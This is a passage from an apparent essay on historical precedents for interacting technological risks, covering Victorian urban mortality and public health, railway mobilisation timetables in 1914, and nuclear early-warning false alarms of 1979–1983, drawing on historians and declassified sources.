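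Deprivation became worse in 1834, when Parliament cut support for the poor. People without work now had to enter a workhouse, where husbands and wives lived apart. Spending on relief fell from about 2 per cent of national income to 1 per cent. Some families could turn to a chapel, a generous employer or a friendly society (a club that insured its members against sickness). Those without such help had little protection in a slump or an epidemic. The newcomers had strained the old system, but Parliament chose to make the cut, so we can't attribute all of this deprivation to industry or crowding.

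Town councils could have prevented some of the disease, but they lacked money and powers. Szreter explains in *Health and Wealth* that the law limited how much they could borrow, and that many let private companies take over the water supply, hoping in vain that the companies would expand it. An 1835 reform then gave control of town government to small property owners, who paid the local taxes and voted to keep them low.

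Parliament set up a national register of births, marriages and deaths in 1836, and by the early 1840s government officials were publishing the towns' death rates and calling many of the deaths preventable. Edwin Chadwick, the civil servant chiefly responsible for the 1834 Poor Law, came to think that illness kept many people from earning a living. His 1842 report called for clean water in every home, regular street cleaning and underground sewers. He wrongly believed that foul smells caused the diseases, but the works he proposed would have helped anyway.

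Chadwick hoped that the Public Health Act of 1848 would make the large towns pay for these works. Local taxpayers refused, and those who could afford it moved to the suburbs. By 1854, a campaign for local self-government had driven Chadwick from office. Officials had already identified the harm and proposed a remedy, but the country's response was weak because people could not agree on who should pay.

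### Did the towns become deadlier?

*Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (Szreter and Mooney, 1998) estimated that life expectancy at birth in towns of more than 100,000 people was 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, lower than in the 1820s. Szreter and Mooney argued that fast-growing industrial towns in the north had become deadlier. This is the best-known evidence that industrial growth raised death rates, but Davenport points out that it comes from very few places. The 1830s estimate uses burial records from Glasgow alone, and the 1840s estimate uses tables for Liverpool and Manchester.

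Those two tables are also hard to compare with later figures. The Liverpool table covers deaths in a single year, 1841. The Manchester one leaves out the more rural parts of the district, which later figures include. Davenport recalculated life expectancy from seven years of deaths, 1838 to 1844, in seven large towns. Here are some of her results, followed by Szreter and Mooney's own figures for later decades:

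| Life expectancy at birth, in years | 1838–44 | 1851–60 | 1861–70 | 1871–80 | 1881–90 | 1891–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool | 27 | 27 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Manchester | 28 | 30 | 29 | 32 | 35 | 36 |
| Birmingham | 36 | 35 | 35 | 37 | 39 | 38 |
| Average of the seven towns | 33 | 33 | 33 | 35 | 37 | 39 |

On these figures, life in the large towns was short, but there was no crisis that peaked in the 1840s and then passed. Davenport had no comparable records for these towns before 1838, so she looked for an earlier rise in deaths elsewhere. In eight English parishes, an average of 76 in every 1,000 one-year-olds died before their fifth birthday in 1825–37. In the districts around those parishes, the average was 96 in 1838–44. Most of the districts were about as densely populated as the parishes, so crowding does not explain the difference. One of the sharpest rises, from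 48 to 86, was in Morchard Bishop, an isolated farming parish in Devon. Deaths among young children also rose in the Swedish countryside and in Stockholm, a city that hardly grew in the first half of the century.

Davenport mainly suspects scarlet fever. Doctors saw many cases in the early nineteenth century but few deaths. The disease became much more lethal in the 1830s, probably because the bacteria had changed, and became milder again after about 1870 in both town and country. In the 1850s it caused 13 per cent of deaths at ages one to four in England and Wales. The average death rate at those ages in Davenport's eight districts was then about 99 per 1,000, 23 more than in the parishes before 1837. If scarlet fever caused 13 per cent of deaths there too, it would account for about 13 of the extra 23. This rough estimate leaves room for other causes, and Davenport mentions the Irish famine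 and rising population density.

If she is right, the rise in child deaths is poor evidence that industry and crowding made each other worse, because child deaths also rose in places with little of either. It is equally hard to blame the rise on town councils' unwillingness to spend, since they did not govern rural Devon.

The towns were still far more dangerous than the countryside. In the 1850s, 216 of every 1,000 babies born in central Manchester died within a year, compared with 88 in the district around Morchard Bishop. But much of this danger was old. In mid-eighteenth-century London, 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies died within a year. Towns became healthier over the following decades, partly because doctors learned to prevent smallpox, and even in Manchester and Liverpool infant mortality never rose to London's earlier level. Crowding could evidently kill on a large scale without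 factories, so to find out what industry added, we need to compare more and less industrial places in the same years.

### What smoke and foul water added

Nobody measured air pollution systematically in the 1850s, so Beach and Hanlon (2018), in *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy*, estimated each district's coal use from its industries and how much coal those industries typically burned. They used wind patterns to separate the effect of smoke from that of other conditions in industrial places, since a district downwind of heavy coal users received their smoke regardless of its own housing or wages.

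Researchers found that an increase in coal use of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much districts differed, raised infant mortality by 6 to 8 per cent. Industrial coal explained roughly a third of the extra mortality in towns. *Effects of coal-based air pollution on mortality rates*, a summary of the research, very roughly estimates that the air in Britain's industrial cities was about as polluted as the air in industrial cities in China and India in the 2010s.

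In *Pollution and Mortality in the 19th Century*, Hanlon attributes 30 to 40 per cent of the link between population density and death rates in 1851–60 to industrial pollution, and nearly 60 per cent of it in 1900. Much of the apparent effect of crowding therefore came from pollution. He also estimates that the growth in industrial coal use between 1851 and 1900 shortened life expectancy by at least 0.57 years.

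The link between industry and foul water is weaker. Cholera spreads through water contaminated with sewage, so *Cholera as a 'sanitary test' of British cities, 1831–1866* (Davenport, Satchell and Shaw-Taylor, 2019) uses deaths from the disease to judge each town's water. It finds that industrial and manufacturing towns were not at special risk. In 1849, cholera killed more than 5 in every 1,000 people in the ports of Hull and Liverpool, but had little effect in most textile towns and hardly any in Birmingham. Sewage was a danger wherever people lived close together without drains, whether or not they worked in factories.

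### How the harms receded

Towns began to spend heavily on water and sewers only in the 1870s. Parliament had extended the vote in town elections in 1869, and many of the new voters were working men who did not pay local property taxes directly. Joseph Chamberlain, a screw manufacturer, won their support in Birmingham with a programme of public works. The town borrowed money to take over local monopolies and spent the profits on services. Glasgow and other cities competed to do the same. By 1905 total spending by local governments had, for a short time, overtaken that of central government.

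Chapman (2019), in *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline, 1861–1900*, estimated how many lives infrastructure investment saved. In his 2017 draft, he measured investment by the total loans that local authorities still owed. When he compared changes in investment and mortality within the same places, investment explained about 30 per cent of the fall in deaths between 1861 and 1900.

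This estimate may be too low, because unhealthy towns had more reason to build sewers, which makes sewers look less effective. When Chapman used each town's past investment to predict its current investment, the share rose to as much as 60 per cent. But past investment may also have been a response to disease, so the higher figure is less certain. Deaths from both airborne and waterborne diseases fell where towns invested more.

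The economist Toke Aidt and his co-authors found that sewers built after 1880 brought more benefit in towns that had also invested more in their water supply, so the remedies interacted too. Between 1845 and 1884, investment in water was associated with lower infant and child mortality. This suggests that the towns that waited until the 1870s lost lives by waiting, even if their delay did not cause the rise in child deaths in the 1830s.

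Public works were not the only reason people began to live longer. The physician Thomas McKeown attributed most of the gain to economic growth, better food and higher living standards. Szreter (2002), in *Rethinking McKeown*, objects that this leaves out the politics of public health. If Chapman's lower estimate is right, McKeown's explanation could still account for much of the gain, especially as real wages more than doubled between 1840 and 1900. The decline of scarlet fever also saved many children, whether or not their councils had invested in public works.

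Large-scale spending on sanitation began about thirty years after Chadwick's report, and life expectancy in British towns did not catch up with the countryside until the 1930s. Smoke took longer to control. Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956, after a London smog killed thousands of people in 1952. Many people died because of these delays, but the harm built up slowly enough that late remedies, such as sewers built thirty years after they were needed, still worked.

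### Applying the three conditions

The case meets the condition of separate origins. Towns were growing because English farming was productive, and miners were digging coal, before steam engines had much effect on either. Industry later made the towns grow faster.

Historians can also trace a causal link from steam power to infant deaths. Steam power allowed owners to build factories in towns, the factories drew in workers, and both burned coal close to where people lived. Beach and Hanlon's research supplies the last step, from industrial coal to the deaths. The evidence does not support a similar chain from factories to foul water.

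None of these researchers measured the interaction directly, so it is harder to establish whether crowding and smoke together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Their figures allow a rough illustration. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 babies die in a clean rural district, and that crowding alone doubles this to 200. Suppose also that smoke raises infant mortality by 7 per cent wherever it occurs, the middle of Beach and Hanlon's range. Smoke would then add 7 deaths per 1,000 births in the country but 14 in the crowded town. The separate effects of crowding and smoke add up to 107 extra deaths (100 plus 7) and the joint effect is 114, so the interaction is 7 deaths per 1,000 births.

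That is small compared with the 100 deaths from crowding, but the comparison leaves out how many people breathe the smoke. The same smoke would kill fewer than one baby a year in a rural parish with 100 births a year, but 140 in a crowded town with 10,000. Smoke and crowding therefore probably meet the third condition, provided that smoke was at least as harmful, in percentage terms, to town babies as to country babies. The rise in child deaths in the 1830s, which writers often blame on industrial growth, is much weaker evidence.

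## Railways, telegraphs and mass armies before 1914

British towns had decades to build their sewers, but in the summer of 1914 European governments had only days, and at the end hours, to prevent a war. The war killed some 10 million soldiers and 7 million civilians, according to History News Network's *What Historians Get Wrong About The First World War* (2014). New technology made a war of that size possible, but historians still disagree about whether it also made the war hard to avoid.

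### Trains, telegrams and guns

By the 1860s Prussia was using railways to carry armies, and other continental powers copied its railway planning and its system of conscription. Young men served for two or three years and then went home, but stayed on a list of reservists for many years. A state could therefore have a huge army at little cost in peacetime, though most of the soldiers would be at work in fields and factories when a crisis began. To mobilise, a government had to call them up, equip them and send them to the frontier. Railways allowed it to do most of this in about two weeks.

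Moving an army by rail took a great deal of planning. The historian Paul Ham, in *War by train timetable*, cites the German planners' own figure of 20,800 trains to mobilise their army. One late train could delay every train behind it on the line, so staff had to prepare the orders in advance. *A fruitful collaboration* explains, for the British case, that the sudden traffic would otherwise choke the network. Once the trains were running, a government could not easily send its army somewhere else.

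Alliances linked one country's mobilisation schedule to another's. France and Russia had agreed to mobilise if Germany and its allies began to, with 1.3 million French soldiers and at least 700,000 to 800,000 Russians, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

The electric telegraph, in commercial use since the 1840s, allowed a government to call up a million men in one evening. Ambassadors had once waited weeks for instructions and often used their own judgement in the meantime. With the telegraph, they and their opponents could get an answer the same day.

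By 1900 infantry also had magazine rifles and machine guns. The French field gun of 1897 absorbed its own recoil, so its crew could fire 15 or more shells a minute without re-aiming after each shot. Many armies filled their shells with picric acid, a high explosive that dyers had earlier used to colour silk yellow.

Most of this helped defenders. They could fire from trenches behind barbed wire, and trains could bring up their reserves faster than attackers could advance on foot. The American political scientist Stephen Van Evera shows in *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984) that European generals and politicians mostly believed the advantage lay with attackers. They largely overlooked the evidence from the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War.

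Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, claimed to prove by arithmetic that better guns favour the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the margin rises to 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and Foch assumed that both sides were equally exposed. In practice the defenders could lie in a trench while the attackers crossed open ground under 10,000 bullets a minute.

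### Why it seemed to pay to move first

Van Evera identifies three conditions that together give a state a reason to mobilise before its rival: it can start in secret, the head start changes the balance of forces, and the new balance allows it to take or hold more territory. If any of these is missing, the state loses nothing by waiting.

In 1914, many leaders thought all three were present. The French commander Joseph Joffre told his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. The chief of the Russian general staff warned that Russia might lose the war before it was ready to fight. Russia had recent reason to worry, because its intelligence service had failed to notice Austria-Hungary mobilising near the Russian border in 1912.

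The possible head start was short. During the crisis, governments usually detected signs of a rival's secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response within a day or two. Van Evera concludes that a country could gain at most about two to four days by going first. By Joffre's rule, France would have lost between 20 and 48 miles of territory in that time, which explains why French generals begged for speed. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, was less anxious. At one point he seemed to think that Germany could safely mobilise two or three days after Russia because it would still finish earlier.

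Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. The usual account is that General Alfred von Schlieffen planned to use Germany's faster mobilisation to defeat France before Russia was ready, and then send the army east. Every day that Russia prepared before Germany did left one day less for the campaign in France. Historians still argue about this plan. Terence Zuber rejects the usual account in *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan*, and several others have defended it.

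Germany's route to France ran through Belgium, and its army needed the railway junction at Liège with the bridges and tunnels intact, so German troops had to surprise the Belgians there long before the rest of the army had assembled. Other countries could mobilise and then wait at the frontier while diplomats talked, but Germany's plan allowed no such pause. The generals kept the attack on Liège so secret that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not know about it.

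### From the ultimatum to the general war

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary did not act for nearly four weeks, but the crisis then moved quickly.

| Date | Decision | Politics or timetable? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary sends Serbia an ultimatum with a 48-hour limit | Politics. With German support, it hoped to crush Serbia before other powers could step in |
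| 24–26 July | Russia decides to support Serbia and secretly starts to prepare; France takes early measures of its own | The support was political, and the secrecy was meant to gain time on the timetable |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | Politics |
| 29 July | Russia orders partial mobilisation, against Austria-Hungary only | Mostly politics, as a warning, with some fear of secret Austrian measures |
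| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilisation | Mostly timetable |
| 31 July | Germany demands that Russia stop | Both |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia, mobilises and enters Luxembourg; France mobilises | Mostly timetable |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France | Timetable, since the German plan began in the west |
| 4 August | German troops enter Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany | Timetable for Germany, politics for Britain |

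The declaration of war on Serbia is the clearest example of a political decision. Austria-Hungary sent it by telegram about two weeks before its army was ready to invade, though no railway schedule required it to act so early. A German diplomat explained at the time that the purpose was to prevent mediation.

Timetables mattered most between 29 and 31 July. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, had announced a partial mobilisation to pressure Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany. Russia's generals then told him they had no plan for one, and that improvising it would disrupt the trains needed for a general mobilisation later. This left Russia to choose between mobilising against both empires and backing down. Van Evera suspects the generals exaggerated the difficulty because they thought a partial mobilisation was dangerous anyway.

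News of the partial mobilisation alarmed Bethmann, and at 3 a.m. on 30 July he sent a telegram demanding that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. That afternoon in St Petersburg, Tsar Nicholas II at first refused to order general mobilisation, saying he did not want to be responsible for sending thousands of men to their deaths. Sazonov persuaded him, and the order went out at 6 p.m., about fifteen hours after Bethmann's telegram. Berlin had reliable confirmation by 11.45 the next morning and ordered its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m.

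Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, made his best offer that same day. He said Britain would not fight alongside France and Russia if they rejected a reasonable German proposal. This might have changed the outcome a week earlier, but Germany had already learned of the Russian order, probably before Grey drafted his telegram.

On 1 August the Kaiser also tried to intervene, asking General Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east and not attack France. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions, and that the result would be a mob without supplies. Here too, several historians think Moltke overstated the problem.

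### Did the timetables cause the war?

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", a line quoted in Bruno Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*. In *War by Time-Table* (1969), Taylor blamed a flaw in the war plans, above all Germany's, that would turn mobilisation into general war once someone set it off. He also drew a lesson for the nuclear age in that book, that in 1914 "the deterrent failed to deter".

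Van Evera explains the timetables by the beliefs of the people who wrote them. If Germany had understood how strong its defences were, it could have held its western frontier and attacked only Russia, or mobilised without attacking at all. Russia could have left its border with Germany alone. The war might then have stayed in eastern Europe or the Balkans. His explanation is better than Taylor's because it accounts for the schedules as well as their effects. It also changes the role of technology, since the weapons favoured waiting but planners thought they favoured haste. Even so, Van Evera claims only that the war was "in some modest measure" the result of states trying to move first. He also thinks Germany decided to attack after Russia's partial mobilisation, before it knew of the general one, so the inflexible Russian plan may not have mattered much.

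Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues that German leaders chose war knowing that it would probably be long. He denies that the war was an accident, or that they misjudged modern war, relied on a plan for quick victory, or lost control of events. There is good evidence that Moltke, at least, had few illusions about a quick victory. In 1905 he predicted that a war with France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle" that would exhaust Germany even if it won. 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* agrees that Moltke came to expect a long war, although Schlieffen had thought that France would fall within weeks.

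Since *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), Marc Trachtenberg, a scholar of international politics, has questioned the view that the war was inadvertent. In a later essay in Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues' *New Light on 1914* (2017), he points out that Russia tried to hide its preparations of 24–26 July, which it would hardly have done if it thought them harmless. French and Russian staff officers knew the outline of the Schlieffen plan, as Turner notes in *Russian Mobilization 1914*, so they could foresee how Germany would react. *The First World War and the End of the Habsburg Monarchy* recounts that on 29 July Moltke explained to Bethmann how mobilisation would bring in one ally after another. The politicians had at least a rough idea of what mobilisation would lead to.

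Trachtenberg largely accepts that the Russian order cut short negotiations that might have succeeded, but adds that governments became serious about a settlement only because the mobilisations had made war likely. German leaders thought Russia was bluffing until 29 July. The military steps that convinced them otherwise also gave them a reason to attack before it was too late.

Leaders also had motives for war that did not come from mobilisation schedules. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent, and Bethmann later admitted that the generals had told him Germany could fight without defeat now, "but not in two years". Trachtenberg finds similar thinking in France, where President Raymond Poincaré feared on 6 August that Germany might accept American mediation. Dale Copeland, replying in the same forum, calls this parallel misleading. He argues that France and Russia prepared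 because they thought war was imminent, while Germany preferred a continental war to a settlement. If Copeland is right, the order in which countries mobilised hardly matters, and more time would not have kept the peace.

Bethmann's telegram of 30 July is some evidence against that, at least after he had reason to fear that Britain would join in. Van Evera plausibly suggests that Germany slightly preferred war against France and Russia to peace, but preferred peace to a war that also included Britain. On this view, Germany took a political gamble and discovered too late that it was losing, and the timetables made it much harder to withdraw.

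The powers that went to war in 1914 had similar railways and war plans in 1912 and 1913, yet they settled two Balkan crises without a general war. Railway timetables therefore cannot have been sufficient to cause the war. Richard Ned Lebow, in *What can International Relations Theory learn from the origins of World War I?*, writes that leaders tended to exaggerate the constraints on themselves and the freedom of others. Ministers who said that the timetables left them no choice may have been describing their fears or making excuses.

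Scholars also built these theories partly on 1914, and Levy and Vasquez warn in *The Outbreak of the First World War* that a case which inspired a theory cannot serve as an independent test of it. The consensus may also change again. *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (1914-1918-online, 2016) describes each consensus of the past century as fragile and short-lived.

### Bloch's forecast

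Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who had made his fortune largely in railways, foresaw much of this in a multi-volume study of future war published in 1898. He expected rifles and artillery to make frontal attacks so deadly that soldiers on both sides would dig in, and wrote that a spade would be as important to them as a rifle. Neither side would be able to win decisively, and the war would go on until hunger, debt and revolution broke the countries fighting it. He therefore concluded, as *And though this world, with devils filled, should threaten to undo us* summarises it, that a war between great powers would be political suicide.

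Bloch's method was unusual because he considered the trends together. He asked what would happen when armies of millions met modern firepower, and what that would do to economies that depended on trade and credit. He correctly foresaw the trenches, the deadlock and the exhaustion of the First World War, and revolutions did follow in Russia and Germany.

He underestimated how long modern states could keep going. Governments rationed food, borrowed enormous sums and took control of industry, and the war lasted more than four years. It also ended in a breakthrough rather than deadlock, which the Allies achieved in 1918 with better artillery methods, tanks and fresh American troops. His most serious mistake, though, was the political judgment that war had become impossible for any leader who understood it.

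Many soldiers disagreed with Bloch. British and French officers taught that morale could overcome firepower, and that attacking was itself good for morale. Japan's victory over Russia in 1904–05 seemed to confirm this, since Japanese infantry had taken Russian trenches despite very heavy casualties. Officers could accept Bloch's facts about rifles and conclude only that their men needed more courage.

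People who did accept his conclusion could also find it reassuring. *And though this world, with devils filled, should threaten to undo us* describes a widespread feeling that such an uncontrollable war was unlikely to happen. That belief can encourage governments to take risks, because a government that expects its rival to avoid a suicidal war will also expect it to back down. In July 1914, Austria-Hungary and Germany wrongly expected Russia to back down.

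The prospect of a terrible war did not deter Moltke, because he compared war in 1914 with a war in 1917 that he thought Germany would lose, rather than with lasting peace. Bloch had explained how bad a war would be, but people who thought one was inevitable still had a reason to start it early. To change their minds, Bloch would have had to persuade them that the later war was avoidable.

### Did these risks converge?

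The case meets the condition that the technologies have separate origins. Railways grew out of the coal trade, telegraphs out of research on electricity, and high explosives out of chemistry. Armies influenced them later. Russia's railways in Poland, for example, had a military purpose, and Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared their completion.

Railways and firepower increased the scale of the killing, and historians can trace how in detail. Trains brought millions of men to the front, guns stopped them from advancing, and more trains brought shells and replacements for the dead. The causal link between railway timetables and the outbreak of war is well documented for the last days of July 1914, when the schedules created what Perrow would call tight coupling, but weak for the decisions that began the crisis.

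The scale of the killing also meets the condition of joint harm. No country could have fed and supplied millions of men in the same trenches for four years without railways. Modern firepower kept attackers from breaking through as the Germans had in 1870, when they also had railways and conscripts but the French had far fewer rapid-firing weapons. France lost about 140,000 soldiers in that war and nearly 1.4 million in 1914–18. Other things had also changed, including the number of countries involved, but the later war lasted so long largely because trains and guns together created a deadlock.

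It is harder to say how much the timetables added to the chance of war. They left six governments two to four days to negotiate by telegram, which was short, but much longer than the half-hour that missiles would later allow. A slower schedule might only have postponed a continental war if German leaders wanted one, but if Bethmann meant what he wrote on 30 July, one more week could have been enough for Grey's offer to reach him in time.

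## Nuclear weapons, missiles and computers

Nuclear-armed missiles left governments far less time to decide than they had in July 1914. No country has ever fired one at another, so most of the possible harm has not happened. This case is still the strongest candidate for a precedent similar in kind to AI, because several new technologies combined and made one another more dangerous.

### Four technologies that began apart

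Nuclear weapons came out of laboratory chemistry and physics. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin in 1938, and the United States tested a fission bomb in July 1945. The first hydrogen bomb, which used a fission explosion to fuse light atoms, followed in November 1952. It had about 700 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, but it weighed more than 70 tonnes, so no aircraft or rocket could carry it.

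Long-range rockets began with enthusiasts who wanted to travel in space. Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, in Massachusetts. In the 1930s the German army paid for the work that led to the V-2.

Inertial guidance grew out of navigation at sea, where ships were using gyroscopic compasses before the First World War. Gyroscopes hold a platform steady while instruments on it measure every change of speed, and a computer adds up the changes to work out where the vehicle is. The system needs no outside signal, so an enemy can't jam it.

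Computerised early warning grew out of a flight simulator project. The US Navy asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a simulator in 1944, and its engineers decided they needed a digital computer fast enough to keep up with a pilot. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force adopted the computer to track bombers by radar. By the mid-1950s the armed forces were paying for all four technologies, but each had its own earlier history.

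### How they made one another more dangerous

The V-2 often missed its target by miles. The US Air Force at first wanted its intercontinental missile to land within about 1,500 feet, which guidance systems of the time were far from achieving. In 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann advised that accuracy of two or three miles would be enough if the missile carried one of the lighter hydrogen bombs then in development. A year later, von Neumann published an essay on the dangers of technology.

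The committee could relax the accuracy requirement because a hydrogen bomb could destroy its target from farther away, which made an inaccurate missile worth building. The distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its force. A one-megaton warhead has about 67 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, so it flattens buildings about four times as far away.

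Better guidance later allowed missiles to threaten the other side's missiles as well as its cities. By the same cube-root rule, a warhead that lands half as far from a concrete missile silo needs only an eighth of the explosive yield to destroy it. A government that may lose its missiles on the ground has a reason to launch them early, much as French generals in 1914 had a reason to call up their reservists first.

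Missile programmes also helped to pay for better electronics. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor, both private firms, invented the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959. In 1962 a circuit cost about $50, too much for most commercial customers. The Minuteman II missile and Apollo moon programmes bought them anyway, because a guidance computer had to be small, light and reliable. Manufacturers learned to make circuits in bulk by filling these orders, and by 1968 the average price was little more than $2. Later missiles used the better circuits, and could carry several warheads and steer each to a different target. Chips would probably have become cheap without missile programmes, but more slowly.

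One can define the risk of nuclear war as the chance of a war multiplied by the damage it would do, so increases in the two compound each other. Hydrogen bombs raised the damage, and fast missiles and fallible computers could raise the chance because they left less time to correct a mistake.

Missiles could also make war less likely. Missile submarines are so hard to find that a government can absorb an attack and still strike back, which removes the need to launch quickly. Whether the combination made war more likely therefore depends partly on how governments planned to use the weapons.

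### From hours of warning to minutes

A bomber flying at 500 miles an hour needs ten hours to cover 5,000 miles. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact, according to the US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The time available for a decision is shorter, because someone has to detect the launch first. The missile figures here come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents:

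| American warning system | Period | Attack it was meant to detect | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic radar lines | 1950s | Bombers | Hours |
| Ballistic Missile Early Warning System | Early 1960s | Intercontinental missiles | About 15 minutes |
| Coastal radars | Late 1960s | Missiles from submarines | 3 to 7 minutes |
| Infrared satellites | Early 1970s | Intercontinental missiles | 25 to 30 minutes |

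Satellites can detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, so they restored some of the warning time lost to missiles. They helped much less against missiles launched from a submarine near the coast.

Soviet radars gave about 15 minutes' warning. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, wrote that the Soviet Union added satellites to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, has since argued instead that the satellites did not lengthen the time for a decision, because the Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to confirm an attack early.

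### A simulated attack and a 46-cent chip

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missiles, displayed a full-scale Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the same attack appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, so it didn't look like a local glitch. Bomber crews boarded their aircraft, missile crews went on the highest alert, and ten fighters took off. The airborne command post from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

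The attack was a simulation. NORAD was testing software on the computers that also handled live warnings, and test data got into the live system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

It is not clear how quickly the officers realised their mistake. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles. According to a later summary of documents from the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens. If both accounts are right, NORAD still believed the alarm after others had rejected it.

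The most famous story about these alarms is also hard to date. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive page dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates blames exercise tapes, which fits November, but the time of the call fits June better.

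The June alarm began at about 2.25 a.m. Washington time, when the display at SAC headquarters showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles, and at 2.37 the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles from submarines.

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

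Their procedures continued anyway. At 2.49 the duty officer at the Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in senior commanders. The senators say he did so to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also set off precautions, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific about ten minutes after NORAD had judged the warning false. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023), which rebuilt this timeline from declassified documents, finds no good explanation for the conference. The alert lasted 33 minutes, slightly longer than the flight of an intercontinental missile.

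The fault was in a 46-cent integrated circuit. To check that its lines were working, NORAD continually sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The circuit replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its own staff saw nothing wrong.

On 6 June, engineers ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack appeared again. Although everyone had reason to distrust the display, SAC sent its crews back to their aircraft and took 13 minutes to stand down after the conference ended. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter the next day that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again. A contractor's analysis later identified the chip as the cause, but its failure doesn't explain every figure. Displays showed 9,000 missiles in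 a six-second episode on 28 May and six missiles on 6 June.

### Sunlight on the clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet satellite-warning centre south of Moscow when the system reported a missile launch from the United States. It eventually reported five launches. Forden and his co-authors think the satellite saw sunlight reflected by high clouds over a missile base in Montana. Engineers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light, but near the autumn equinox the sun, clouds and satellite lined up in a way that produced this reflection.

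Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but could not see any missiles in the satellite's picture. Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, that an attack without warning was unlikely, and that the satellite system was new and not very reliable.

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were unusually bad in the autumn of 1983. A secret American review concluded in 1990 that the United States might have unintentionally put those relations "on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). Many people therefore credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war.

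Podvig calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated". In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send a preliminary command to open the communication channels. The General Staff would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before asking for an order to fire. Podvig finds no evidence that senior officers in 1983 were about to take even the first of these steps.

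### How close the alarms came to war

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied Perrow's theory of normal accidents to nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, the alarms of 1979 and 1980 were symptoms of a badly designed command system, and officials avoided that conclusion by blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape. Sagan also argues that the same faults could have done much more harm during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

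The causes of the alarms support Sagan. The June 1980 error arose in a message meant to check the lines. In 1979 a simulation had entered the live American warning system, and the same kind of mistake had occurred independently in the Soviet Union in January 1978. The commander of a radar unit in the Far East was showing his equipment to a senior party official and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. A simulated Chinese attack reached the General Staff, and an army command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

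Hart and Goldwater thought the system had worked, because people recognised the error and prevented any irreversible step. They wrote that the United States had "in no way" come close to nuclear war. Officers were used to dismissing false signals. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 3,703 routine conferences, mostly about harmless heat sources and other natural signals, and another 147 about possible threats. Only four incidents led to a Threat Assessment Conference, and none reached the level at which the president would join.

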